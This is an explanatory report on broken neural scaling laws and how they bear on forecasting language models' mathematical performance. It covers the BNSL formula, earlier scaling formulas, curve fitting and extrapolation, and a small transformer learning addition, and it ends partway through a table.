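# Broken neural scaling laws and the scaling of mathematical problem solving in language models

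## What is a scaling law, and what does it mean for one to break?

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to data, that relates an AI model's performance to the resources used to make it. Researchers train a series of small models, fit a curve to their results and extend it to predict how well a larger model will perform. The curve is often very regular when it measures how well language models predict the next piece of a text, which is the task they learn from, but frequently not when it measures how well they do mathematics. As models get larger, they may fail nearly every problem at first, then improve steeply over a fairly narrow range of sizes, then level off. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) proposed a formula for curves with such bends, which joins several simple curves smoothly end to end.

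### Scale and performance

The horizontal axis of a scaling curve usually shows parameters, data or compute. Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Researchers measure data in tokens (words or fragments of words) and compute in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations). Training compute depends on the other two. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates that training takes about six FLOPs per parameter per token, so a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens needs roughly $5.9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOPs.

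The vertical axis shows performance, and the choice of measure matters a great deal. Training loss is the average error of the model's next-token predictions. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2.38 means that the model typically gave the right token a chance of about 1 in 11. Downstream accuracy is the share of benchmark problems that the model answers correctly.

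Loss is averaged over an enormous number of tokens, most of which have nothing to do with mathematics, while accuracy on a mathematics test depends on getting whole answers right. A smooth curve for one therefore does not guarantee a smooth curve for the other. Kaplan and colleagues raised this worry by comparing loss to economic growth. The smooth growth of an economy does not reveal the particular technologies behind it, and smooth improvement in loss may likewise hide what look like qualitative changes in ability. Later experience supports their concern. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes predicting performance on actual tasks from training loss as the harder part of the forecasting problem, and one that is still unsolved.

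### Power laws and logarithmic axes

Most scaling laws for loss are power laws, of the form $y = b\,x^{-c}$. Taking the logarithm of both sides gives

$$\log y = \log b - c \log x,$$

which is the equation of a straight line with slope $-c$. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal multiplications, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. A power law is straight on such axes because multiplying $x$ by a given factor always multiplies $y$ by the same factor.

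For example, Kaplan and colleagues fitted a power law relating loss to model size, with an exponent of 0.076. Their formula gives a loss of 3.37 for 10 million parameters, 2.83 for 100 million, and 2.38 for a billion. The curve flattens on ordinary axes, since the first 90 million extra parameters lower the loss by 0.54 and the next 900 million lower it by only 0.45. But it is a straight line on logarithmic axes, because each tenfold increase in parameters multiplies the loss by 0.84 and each doubling multiplies it by 0.95.

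Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power of compute, with an exponent of about 0.05, when the compute is split well between parameters and data. At that exponent, halving the loss would take about a million times as much compute.

No amount of compute can bring the loss to zero, because text is not perfectly predictable. A fuller version of the law adds a constant for this irreducible loss, $L(C) = L_\infty + A\,C^{-\alpha}$, and the excess $L - L_\infty$ then forms a straight line on log-log axes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, gives this as the basic definition and adds that different experimental regimes can have different slopes. On that view, a scaling law is a local empirical model, and a change of slope along the curve is unsurprising.

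### How researchers established the laws for loss

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) trained models on increasingly large subsets of data in machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. In all four, they found that error fell as a power law in the amount of training data. Existing theory mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, but the measured exponents were between 0.07 and 0.35. Better model designs reduced the error without increasing the exponent.

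They also sketched a full learning curve, which already has bends in it. With very little data, a model can only guess, and the curve is flat. Next comes the power-law region, and then a second flat region where only irreducible error remains. They saw the first flat region in their own experiments, where image classifiers trained on fewer than about 25 examples of each kind of object did no better than chance. They had reached the last region only on toy problems, not on any real application.

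Kaplan and colleagues applied the method to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and reported trends that in some cases spanned more than seven orders of magnitude. They saw no deviation from these trends at the upper end, but they worked out that their laws must eventually contradict each other. One law described how loss falls with compute, and another how it falls with data. Because their recommended way of training added little data as compute grew, the first law would at some point predict a lower loss than the second allowed. They estimated that this would happen at around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten.

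Two years later, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) revised the advice on how to use additional compute. For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended a model 5.5 times larger and 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and concluded that both should grow about equally, by a little over threefold each. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustments made to a model during training. Developers normally lower it over the course of a run, but Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for all their models, whatever the length of training. The loss partway through a long schedule is higher than it would be in a run planned to end at that point, so shorter training looked less effective than it was.

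To test their advice, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, on the same compute budget as the earlier 280-billion-parameter Gopher, and Chinchilla did better on a large range of tasks. The resulting rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per parameter, though *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this ratio is best only for minimising training loss on a fixed budget. Developers often train small models on far more data than that, because small models are cheaper to run afterwards. Two models with the same training compute can therefore differ considerably in size and amount of training data, which makes it harder to compare them on a single axis.

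By 2026, researchers regarded these laws highly but with reservations. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, ranks them among the most critical empirical findings in deep learning and sees their main use as deciding how to divide compute between parameters and data, but also discusses how tricky they are to fit. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed the literature and found that studies differ in the equation they fit, how they train and how they find the best curve, any of which can change the conclusion. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) goes further and allows that the power-law form may itself be an artefact of overly restrictive fits. Loss seems to fall smoothly and predictably over the ranges tested, but the exact exponents seem much less trustworthy. Even the data behind Chinchilla curved slightly on a log-log plot, where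 a pure power law would be straight.

### Three things people call a "break"

People use the word "break" for three different events, and a good deal of confusion comes from mixing them.

In the broken neural scaling law, a break is a change in the curve's slope on logarithmic axes, where the curve shifts gradually or sharply from one power law to another. "Break" has this meaning in the rest of the report.

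An inflection point is the place on linear axes where a curve stops getting steeper and starts to flatten, or the reverse. A pure power law never has one, so a curve with an inflection point must also change slope on logarithmic axes. But a curve can change slope on logarithmic axes without having an inflection point, for instance when slow progress becomes slower. Caballero and colleagues emphasize this distinction because several older formulas can bend on logarithmic axes but cannot produce an inflection point on linear ones.

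In the remaining sense, a break is a speedup or slowdown in progress from one year to the next. Scaling laws don't include time as a variable, so if developers had been increasing compute tenfold every two years and began to do so every year, a chart of loss against release date would bend while the scaling law stayed the same. New methods have a similar effect. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher by making better use of the same amount of compute, so a chart by date would show a jump even though compute hadn't increased.

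The choice of axes alone can make the same results look sudden or gradual. In the invented numbers below, each model uses four times the compute of the previous one and solves twice as many problems.

| Compute (arbitrary units) | Accuracy | Points gained | Accuracy multiplied by | Points gained per extra unit of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | – | – | – |
| 4 | 1% | 0.5 | 2 | 0.167 |
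| 16 | 2% | 1 | 2 | 0.083 |
| 64 | 4% | 2 | 2 | 0.042 |
| 256 | 8% | 4 | 2 | 0.021 |
| 1,024 | 16% | 8 | 2 | 0.010 |
| 4,096 | 32% | 16 | 2 | 0.005 |

Charts of model performance often put compute on a logarithmic axis and accuracy on a linear one. On such a chart, the first four models lie almost flat along the bottom and the curve then rises steeply, with about half of the total gain coming in the last step (third column). With both axes logarithmic, the points form a straight line, because the factor in the fourth column is constant. With both axes linear, the curve is steepest at the start and then flattens (last column). The same seven models can therefore be accurately described as showing a sudden leap, steady progress or diminishing returns, depending on the axes.

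The error rate in this table has a break, even though accuracy does not. The share of wrong answers falls from 99.5% to 99% in the first step and from 84% to 68% in the last, so on logarithmic axes the error curve starts almost level, with a slope of about −0.004, and steepens to a slope of about −0.15. A break is a feature of a particular measure plotted against a particular kind of scale, so a report of a break means little unless the reader knows both. The accuracy line also cannot stay straight for long, because two more steps at the same rate would take it to 128%.

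The term "emergent ability" is ambiguous in the same way. Loosely, it means an ability that seems absent in smaller models and appears in larger ones, but authors differ on how abruptly it must appear. The usual reference is a 2022 paper by Wei and colleagues. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* summarises it as documenting capabilities that appear suddenly at scale, while *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) gives a stricter wording, under which they appear discontinuously at specific thresholds instead of improving gradually. The invented models would fit the loose definition, since the smallest of them would more likely than not score zero on an exam of 100 problems, and an observer could reasonably conclude that it had no ability at all. They would not fit the strict definition, because the underlying improvement has no jumps.

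### GSM8K, MATH and AIME

Most of the evidence on mathematical scaling comes from a few benchmarks. GSM8K, published in 2021, consists of grade-school word problems. To solve one, a model has to work out which quantities in a short story matter and then do a few steps of arithmetic.

MATH, from the same year, is much harder. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) presents 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, with 5,000 set aside for testing. The problems cover seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, and are rated from 1 to 5 for difficulty. Most can't be solved with a standard classroom method, so the solver has to find an approach. A program compares the model's final answer with the correct one, allowing for different ways of writing the same number, and gives no partial credit.

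The language models of 2021 scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. For comparison, Hendrycks and colleagues gave 20 of the problems to each of six university students, who had an hour and no calculator. One student who disliked mathematics got 8 right. Another, a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, got 18 right and missed the other two through arithmetic errors. With so few people and problems, the students' scores are rough markers, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge.

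The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is one of the contests that MATH draws on, and Hendrycks and colleagues place its problems at level 5. Each exam has fifteen problems, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Accuracy on a single exam therefore changes in steps of almost seven percentage points.

Blind guessing doesn't help much on any of the three. A weak model still scores about 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test by guessing, but it scores close to zero on these. That near-zero level is the floor, and a model can improve a good deal before its score rises visibly above it.

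### Fitting a curve and extrapolating it

Fitting a curve means choosing the constants in a formula so that it passes close to existing results. Extrapolating means using the fitted curve at scales larger than any of those results. A close fit is only weak evidence that the curve will extrapolate well. Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that their formula, with enough segments, can fit any smooth curve in one variable. They therefore fit it only to the smaller-scale points and judge it by how closely it predicts the larger-scale points they held back.

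Chinchilla was a large test of this kind. In one set of experiments, Hoffmann and colleagues compared models at nine fixed budgets, the largest of which was $3 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs. The extrapolation to Gopher's budget, nearly 200 times larger, held up well enough to pick a better model. However, it only had to predict how to divide the budget between model size and training data, which tolerates more error than predicting a score on a mathematics test. The earlier power laws from Kaplan and colleagues fitted very well, but the recommendation based on them went wrong at larger scales, in part because of how they had set the learning rate.

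Forecasters extrapolate because a developer can usually afford to train its largest model only once, and nobody can yet run the experiments that the hardware of a few years from now will allow. Caballero and colleagues add that the method that works best at small scale is often no longer the best at large scale, so even the decision about what to build depends on a forecast. They also argue that, for safety, developers need to anticipate new abilities, some of which may be dangerous, before they train and release the models that have them. Extrapolation gives plenty of warning when an ability follows a straight line but hardly any when scores are still at zero, since a curve fitted only to models that solve no AIME problems will predict zero at every scale.

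## How does the broken neural scaling law formula work?

The broken neural scaling law (BNSL) takes a power law with a constant added, $y = a + b\,x^{-c_0}$, and multiplies the power-law term by one further factor for each break:

$$y = a + b\,x^{-c_0}\,B_1(x)\,B_2(x)\cdots B_n(x), \qquad B_i(x) = \bigl(1+(x/d_i)^{1/f_i}\bigr)^{-c_i f_i}$$

Here $x$ is the quantity that grows, such as parameters, training data or compute, $y$ is the measure of performance, and $n$ is the number of breaks. Each break $i$ has its own factor $B_i$, so with no breaks the formula reduces to the ordinary law.

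| Constant | What it sets |
|---|---|
| $a$ | The limit that $y$ approaches as $x$ grows without end |
| $b$ | The height of the curve on logarithmic axes |
| $c_0$ | The steepness of the first segment, which has a slope of $-c_0$ on logarithmic axes |
| $c_i$ | The change in slope at break $i$: a positive value makes the curve fall faster, a negative one makes it fall more slowly or even rise |
| $d_i$ | The position of break $i$ on the horizontal axis |
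| $f_i$ | How gradual break $i$ is: the closer to zero, the sharper the break |

Caballero and colleagues call $f_i$ the sharpness of the break, but larger values make the break smoother, so it is easier to think of $f_i$ as a width. The formula has three constants plus three more for each break, so a curve with one break has six.

The measure $y$ can be one that should fall, such as error, or one that should rise, such as a game-playing rating. For benchmark accuracy, it is convenient to fit the share of wrong answers instead, so a model that solves almost no problems on a mathematics benchmark has a $y$ close to 1. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* fits a one-break curve to this error and converts the predictions back into accuracy. Because the formula can give accuracies below 0% or above 100%, the paper limits them to that range.

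### Why the curve is a chain of straight segments

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. With $a = 0$ and $z = \log x$,

$$\log y = \log b - c_0 z - T_1(z) - \dots - T_n(z), \qquad T_i(z) = c_i f_i \log\bigl(1+e^{(z-\log d_i)/f_i}\bigr).$$

The first two terms make a straight line. Each later term $T_i$ contains the function $\log(1+e^u)$, known in machine learning as softplus. Softplus is almost 0 when $u$ is well below zero, because $e^u is tiny, and almost equal to $u$ when $u$ is well above zero, because $e^u$ is then much larger than 1. So the term for break $i$ contributes almost nothing while $x$ is far below $d_i$, and far above $d_i$ it contributes about $c_i(z - \log d_i)$, which is another straight line. Adding this line to the one from the earlier terms gives a straight line with a new slope.

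Differentiating shows how the slope moves from one value to the next:

$$\frac{d\log y}{d\log x} = -c_0 - \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\,s_i(x), \qquad s_i(x) = \frac{(x/d_i)^{1/f_i}}{1+(x/d_i)^{1/f_i}}.$$

The fraction $s_i$ rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at $x = d_i$, so half of the change in slope has happened when the curve reaches the break. $s_i$ goes from 10% to 90% as $x$ grows by a factor of $81^{f_i}$. For $f_i = 0.1$ that factor is 1.55, and the bend looks like a corner. For $f_i = 1$ it is 81, so a researcher whose models span only a factor of 50 in $x$ would not see the whole bend.

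Caballero and colleagues also write out the separate power laws that the curve joins. The first is $b\,x^{-c_0}$. The second starts at the first one's value at $d_1$ and continues with the new exponent, $b\,d_1^{-c_0}(x/d_1)^{-(c_0+c_1)}$. Each later power law follows the same pattern. Splitting the curve this way only works if the breaks are not too smooth and one first subtracts $a$. If $a$ is above zero, the curve for $y$ itself also flattens on logarithmic axes as it nears its limit. That bend is not one of the $n$ breaks, and even the formula with no breaks has it.

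### A worked example

When $a = 0$, $b = 1$, $c_0 = 0$, $c_1 = 1$ and $d_1 = 1000$, the curve starts flat at 1, then falls in inverse proportion to $x$ beyond the break. The table compares a sharp break ($f_1 = 0.1$) with a smooth one ($f_1 = 1$).

| $x$ | $y$, sharp | Slope on log axes, sharp | $y$, smooth | Slope on log axes, smooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.91 | −0.09 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.67 | −0.33 |
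| 1,000 | 0.93 | −0.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 2,000 | 0.50 | −1.00 | 0.33 | −0.67 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | −1.00 | 0.09 | −0.91 |

If $y$ is the share of problems a model gets wrong, both versions describe a model that solves almost no problems at very small scale and about 90% of them at $x = 10{,}000$. In the smooth version, accuracy is 9% at $x = 100$ and 50% at the break. In the sharp version, accuracy is still about 0% at $x = 500$, then reaches 7% at the break and 50% at twice the scale of the break.

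Both curves have the same break in the same place, but only the sharp one has an inflection point on linear axes. To see this, write $u = x/1000$ and $p = 1/f_1$, so that $y = (1+u^p)^{-1/p}$. Differentiating twice and setting the result to zero gives

$$(p-1)(1+u^p) = (p+1)\,u^p, \qquad\text{so}\qquad u^p = \frac{p-1}{2}.$$

The sharp version has $p = 10$, so $u^{10} = 4.5$ and $u \approx 1.16$. The curve therefore falls faster and faster until $x$ is about 1,160, then begins to flatten. The smooth version has $p = 1$, which makes the right-hand side zero, so no positive $x$ satisfies the equation. That curve is $y = 1/(1+u)$, which is steepest at the start. With these values of $c_0$ and $c_1$, the curve has an inflection point exactly when $f_1$ is below 1.

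### The earlier formulas

Caballero and colleagues compare their formula with four others, labeled M1 to M4. The labels come from *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai, 2022), which gathered the first three formulas from earlier work and proposed the fourth. The table uses a common notation for them, in which $b$ and $c$ are positive and $a$, $g$ and $\alpha$ are positive or zero. "Turning back" means that $y$ falls and then rises, or rises and then falls.

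| Name | Formula | Can it turn back? | Can it have an inflection point on linear axes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | $y = b\,x^{-c}$ | No | No |
| M2 | $y = a + b\,x^{-c}$ | No | No |
| M3 | $y = b\,(1/x + g)^{c}$ | No | No |
| M4 | $(y-a)/(y_0-y)^{\alpha} = b\,x^{-c}$ | No | Yes |
| BNSL | as above | Yes | Yes |

A smooth curve can turn back only where its first derivative changes sign, and it has an inflection point only where its second derivative does. For M2 the derivatives are

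$$y' = -bc\,x^{-c-1}, \qquad y'' = bc(c+1)\,x^{-c-2}.$$

Since $x$ is always positive, the first is always negative and the second always positive, which rules out both. M1 is the same curve with $a = 0$.

M3 follows a power law while $x$ is small and levels off at $b\,g^c$ when it is large. It therefore bends on logarithmic axes. But its derivatives are

$$y' = -bc\,x^{-2}\left(\tfrac{1}{x}+g\right)^{c-1}, \qquad y'' = bc\,x^{-4}\left(\tfrac{1}{x}+g\right)^{c-2}(c+1+2gx),$$

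and again every factor is positive, so the signs never change. A variant that researchers have used for image models, $y = a + b(x+d)^{-c}$, is M2 shifted sideways, and the same argument covers it.

M4 needs a different proof because it defines $y$ only implicitly. The constant $y_0$ is the error of a model that guesses, and $y$ lies between $a$ and $y_0$. As $y$ increases from $a$ to $y_0$, the numerator on the left grows and the denominator shrinks or stays the same, so the left side increases. The right side decreases as $x$ grows. A larger $x$ must therefore go with a smaller $y$, so M4 is always monotonic.

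It can have an inflection point, though, and a single example is enough to prove it. Caballero and colleagues take $\alpha = 1$, $b = 1$, $c = 2$, $y_0 = 3/4$ and $a = 1/4$. Solving for $y$ gives

$$y = \frac14 + \frac{1/2}{1+x^2}.$$

This curve falls from 3/4 to 1/4 in an S-shape. Its second derivative has the sign of $3x^2 - 1$, so it changes sign at $x = 1/\sqrt3 \approx 0.58$, where $y = 5/8$.

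Alabdulmohsin and colleagues designed M4 to have this shape. They had trained a simple classifier on artificial data in which a fifth of the labels were wrong, so they knew the lowest possible error in advance. With little data, the classifier did no better than guessing. With more data it improved quickly, but its excess error followed a power law only after this second stage. M2 worked only when they fitted it to data from the last stage. To build M4, they started with a weighted average of the guessing error and the final error, with the weight shifting toward the final error as data grows. They then added $\alpha$ so that setting it to zero recovers M2.

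Most of these formulas are special cases of the BNSL. M1 and M2 have no breaks. M3 can be rewritten as $b\,x^{-c}(1+gx)^{c}$, which is a BNSL with one break at $x = 1/g$, a width fixed at 1 and a slope of zero afterwards. M4 with $\alpha = 1$ is a BNSL with one break, a flat first segment and $f_1 = 1/c_1$. With these settings, the final slope also determines how sharp the break is, so the formula cannot produce a sharp break followed by a gentle slope, whereas the general BNSL sets sharpness and slope separately.

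### Curves that turn back

The slope of the BNSL after break $i$ is $-(c_0 + c_1 + \dots + c_i)$, so the curve rises when the sum in parentheses is negative. For example, suppose $a = 0$, $b = 1$ and $c_0 = 0.5$, with a sharp break at $x = 100$ where $c_1 = -1$ and another at $x = 1000$ where $c_2 = 1.5$. The successive sums are 0.5, −0.5 and 1. The curve falls from 1 at $x = 1$ to 0.1 at $x = 100$, rises to about 0.32 at $x = 1000$, and falls to about 0.03 at $x = 10{,}000$.

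Real models sometimes behave like this, and researchers call it double descent. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) defines it as error that decreases, then increases, then decreases again as the number of parameters grows. At first, a larger model captures more of the real structure in its data. Then it begins to overfit, meaning that it also learns quirks of the training examples that do not apply to new ones. Even larger models do better again. Caballero and colleagues fitted a BNSL with two breaks to translation models that show this pattern, and it extrapolated accurately to wider models they had left out of the fit.

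Double descent also occurs in arithmetic. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) trained models of different sizes on modular addition, running each experiment with 11 seeds. In modular addition, the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number. The dip in performance tended to appear when training data was scarce, and it was more pronounced on a harder task that squared the sum before taking the remainder.

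Double descent probably matters less for forecasting large language models than its fame suggests. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), the effect is no longer expected under common practices such as early stopping, which means ending training once results on held-out data stop improving. It also depends on using parameter count to measure a model's complexity, which may be a poor choice. For mathematical benchmarks, the formula's ability to express an inflection point seems more useful than its ability to express double descent.

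The ability to model rising error can also make a BNSL's forecasts wrong. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, point out that if the observed data end on a rising segment, a fitted BNSL will predict that error keeps rising forever, whereas in practice it usually comes down again. In the numerical example above, someone with data only up to $x = 1000$ would fit one break and forecast an error of 1 at $x = 10{,}000$, about thirty times too high.

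### Where the formula came from

Astronomers have long used smoothly broken power laws, and Caballero and colleagues credit them with the idea. One paper they cite, *Direct detection of a break in the teraelectronvolt cosmic-ray spectrum* (Ambrosi, An and colleagues, 2017), used a satellite to count about 1.5 million high-energy electrons and positrons from space. Each doubling of energy cut the number of particles by a factor of about 8.5 below about 914 billion electronvolts, and by a factor of about 15 above it. The smoothly broken law fitted much better than a single power law. Its chi-squared statistic, which measures total misfit, was 23.3, where a good fit should give about 18. The single power law's was 70.2, where a good fit should give about 20.

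The standard formula in astronomy software is almost the same as the BNSL with one break. *SmoothlyBrokenPowerLaw1D* in Astropy, a widely used programming library, contains the same $(x/d)^{1/f}$ term, with an added factor of one half so that its height constant gives the value at the break. Ambrosi and colleagues had an easier task than forecasters of AI performance, because they had measurements on both sides of the break and fixed its smoothness in advance. They wanted to establish that the break existed, while forecasters want to predict performance beyond the last measurement.

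In machine learning, a one-break version had already appeared in passing. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, trained models on English text and then on a limited amount of Python code. They measured how much extra Python the English training was worth, and substituted the answer into an existing scaling law for loss. With the amount of Python held fixed, their result depends on the number of parameters $N$ as

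$$L \approx \left[A\,N^{-p} + B\,N^{-q}\right]^{r} = A^r N^{-pr}\left(1 + \tfrac{B}{A}N^{\,p-q}\right)^{r},$$

where the other letters are positive constants. When $p$ is larger than $q$, the right-hand side is a BNSL with one break and $a = 0$. The first term inside the brackets reflects the limits of a small model, and the second reflects the shortage of Python. For small models the first term dominates, for large ones the second does, and the slope changes as one gives way to the other.

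Caballero and colleagues note that Hernandez and colleagues did not fit this equation to any data, recognise it as a broken power law or consider several breaks. The equation still shows that adding two power laws is enough to produce a break. However, such a break always makes the curve shallower, because the term that falls more slowly comes to dominate the sum. It cannot produce the change from flat to steep that occurs when a model starts to score above the floor on a mathematics test.

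The BNSL has only one horizontal axis, which limits it when developers change model size and training data together. Caballero later worked on an extension, *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), that takes several quantities at once. In the extension, a break happens where a product of powers of those quantities reaches a certain value, so on logarithmic axes the break is a line or a plane instead of a point. A model might then cross the same break with more parameters, more data, or both.

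### Fitting the constants

To fit the formula, Caballero and colleagues first try combinations of values for its constants on a coarse grid and keep the one closest to the data. A standard least-squares routine then starts from that combination and adjusts all the constants together until it finds no further improvement.

The first stage is there because the routine in the second can get stuck at a set of constants where every small adjustment makes the fit worse, even though a quite different set would fit better. The grid soon takes a lot of computation, since ten candidate values for each constant make a million combinations with one break and a billion with two. *RoboJEPA* (2026), which studies models that predict the results of a robot's actions, instead starts the search from many random points. It also adds a light penalty on large constants to discourage extreme solutions.

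Researchers usually measure the gap between the formula's predictions and the data in logarithms, so that errors count by their relative size. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues give the example that predicting 1.0 when the true value is 0.99 and predicting 0.1 when the true value is 0.099 are both errors of about 1%. Without logarithms, the large values of $y$, which usually come from the smallest models, would dominate the fit.

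Caballero and colleagues fit $\log(y+1)$ instead of $\log y$ to avoid numerical trouble near zero, although they score the resulting forecasts with $\log y$. For error rates between 0 and 1, adding 1 gives the weak models more weight in the fit than a purely relative measure would. Under their fitting measure, the first of those two misses is about 5.5 times as large as the second, and about thirty times as large after squaring.

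The least-squares routine works by small adjustments, so it cannot choose the number of breaks, $n$, which must be a whole number. Caballero and colleagues suggest setting aside the last few points available for fitting, fitting curves with different numbers of breaks to the rest, and keeping the number of breaks that best predicts the points set aside. Those points must not include results from the even larger models used to test the final forecast, because the test data would then have influenced the choice of curve.

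*Broken neural scaling laws in materials science* (2026) instead chooses between formulas using the corrected Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalizes each extra constant. A smoothly broken power law scored best, ahead of a plain power law and a power law with a limit. The criterion helps avoid needless complexity, but it uses only data inside the fitted range, so testing on held-out points is closer to a forecaster's task.

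The same method can show whether to discard early points. If a curve has a sharp break at small scale and a gentle one later, the points before the sharp break may not help predict what happens at large scale. A forecaster can then drop them and fit a single break to the rest, which leaves three fewer constants to fit. But discarding points is not always wise. In one case that Caballero and colleagues describe, only one fitted point lay beyond the last break. A single point cannot determine a slope, so the forecast depended on the points before the break.

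The number of data points often limits how well the formula can forecast. Caballero and colleagues also used published results for GPT-3, a family of language models that OpenAI trained in eight sizes. They fitted the formula to the seven smaller models and held back the largest. With one break, the formula has six constants, and they report that seven points were enough on some tasks where scores varied little between seeds. On many other tasks scores varied much more, and an accurate forecast would have needed considerably more points. They found that this problem is generally worse when the horizontal axis is the number of parameters than when it is, for example, the amount of data.

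### Is the formula too flexible?

With enough segments, the BNSL can fit almost any data, which is an obvious objection to it. Caballero and colleagues say they chose the form partly for this flexibility. They answer the objection by reporting that the formula extrapolates well to held-out larger models and often needs few breaks. Most of their published fits use one break.

Extrapolation is the right test even for formulas simpler than the BNSL. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues fitted M2, which has only three constants, to results from an image model trained on up to 500 million examples. Curves with exponents from 0.24 to 0.40 fit the data almost equally well. The closest fit had an exponent of 0.24, which means that doubling the data removes about 15% of the error above the limit. But the curve that best predicted results at one to two billion examples had an exponent of 0.40, which means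 that doubling the data removes about 24%. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) calls this problem the Rashomon effect, a statistician's term for many different models explaining the same data about equally well. A formula with six or nine constants allows more such models.

Accurate extrapolation supports each fitted curve only over the range where someone has checked it. It does not show that smoothly broken power laws are the underlying law of neural networks, though Caballero and colleagues consider this relatively likely. If adding another break can always account for a failed forecast, no single failure counts against the general form. A failed forecast can still show that a particular curve is wrong, provided its number of breaks and its constants were fixed before the larger-scale results came in.

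Each future break has its own constants $c_i$, $d_i$ and $f_i$, which a forecaster can estimate only if the break already affects the observed points. In the worked example, the smooth curve has fallen by 9% at a tenth of the break's scale, which is easy to detect. The sharp curve has fallen by only one part in 100 billion at that point. Even at half the break's scale it has fallen by only about one part in 10,000, so a model there would be expected to solve about one problem in 10,000. A sharp break therefore gives practically no early warning, and Caballero and colleagues ran into this limit when they tried to forecast how a small transformer learns to add.

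## Can the break in learning addition be predicted before it happens?

Caballero and colleagues could forecast how well a small model learns to add four-digit numbers, but only with data from well past the break. They varied the number of training examples and found the break at about 415, but an accurate forecast required results from training sets of at least 720 examples. This is largely because results from before a sharp break show little sign that it is coming.

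### The addition experiment

The model was a transformer with one block, compared with 96 in the largest GPT-3. Its width was 128, meaning that it represented each of the ten symbols in its vocabulary as a list of 128 numbers. These dimensions imply roughly 200,000 parameters. GPT-3 has 175 billion, nearly a million times as many. The training sets contained between 144 and 1,008 problems, out of about 100 million possible pairs of numbers with up to four digits, so the model could not do well on new problems by memorising answers.

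Because each run took less than two hours on one graphics processor, Caballero and colleagues were able to train more than 1,000 models at each training-set size. The models at each size differed only in their seeds (the random starting points of training), and the researchers fitted the formula to the averaged results. The averaged curve has an inflection point on linear axes. A BNSL fitted to the smaller training sets accurately predicted the results for the larger ones.

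This success is limited. Going from 720 examples to 1,008 extends the curve by a factor of only 1.4, and 720 is already 1.7 times the number of examples at which the break occurs, so the steeper segment has begun to show. The rival formula was also fairly easy to beat. In an earlier workshop version of the paper, Caballero and colleagues compare their fit with one of M3, which cannot have an inflection point on linear axes. M4 can, so it would have been a more demanding comparison.

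To find out how much of the difficulty came from random variation between runs, they repeated the exercise with a noiseless simulation. They generated exact points from the curve fitted to the real results and tried to recover the curve from those points, which imitates having infinitely many seeds. Even then, they could extrapolate accurately only with points up to at least 415 examples, which is roughly where the break occurs.

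Another version of the experiment fixed the training set at 992 problems and varied the number of training steps. The curve of test loss, averaged over more than 600 seeds, had two breaks, and a BNSL again extrapolated it accurately. Because the curve shows loss, these breaks cannot be a side effect of marking whole answers right or wrong. The number of breaks evidently depends on which quantity the experimenter increases, even for the same model and task. One candidate explanation for breaks during training is grokking, in which a model fits its training examples long before it can solve new ones.

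### Why early results reveal so little

Curves that look the same before a break can differ greatly after it, as a constructed example shows. The sharp curve ($f = 0.1$) from the previous section's worked example breaks at $x = 1{,}000$. A second curve is identical except that it breaks at $x = 3{,}000$. Their errors differ by about 0.0001 at $x = 500$, but at $x = 10{,}000$ the first curve's error is 0.10 and the second's is 0.30.

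A benchmark of 1,319 questions, the size of the GSM8K test set, cannot detect such a small difference. If a model gets 98% of the questions wrong, the standard error from the choice of questions alone is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.98 \times 0.02}{1319}} \approx 0.004,$$

which is about 40 times the gap between the curves. Shrinking the standard error to half the gap would take more than eight million questions. The noise is smaller if weak models truly solve nothing, but the test still fails. On the curve that breaks at 1,000, a model at $x = 500$ would solve 0.13 questions on average, so it would most likely score zero, just like a model on the other curve.

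The table gives the expected number of correct answers out of 1,319. It includes a third curve, which breaks at 1,072 and then falls twice as steeply on logarithmic axes.

| $x$ | Break at 1,000, final slope −1 | Break at 3,000, final slope −1 | Break at 1,072, final slope −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.13 | almost 0 | 0.13 |
| 700 | 3.7 | almost 0 | 3.7 |
| 1,000 | 88 | almost 0 | 103 |
| 2,000 | 660 | 2.3 | 940 |
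| 10,000 | 1,187 | 923 | 1,304 |

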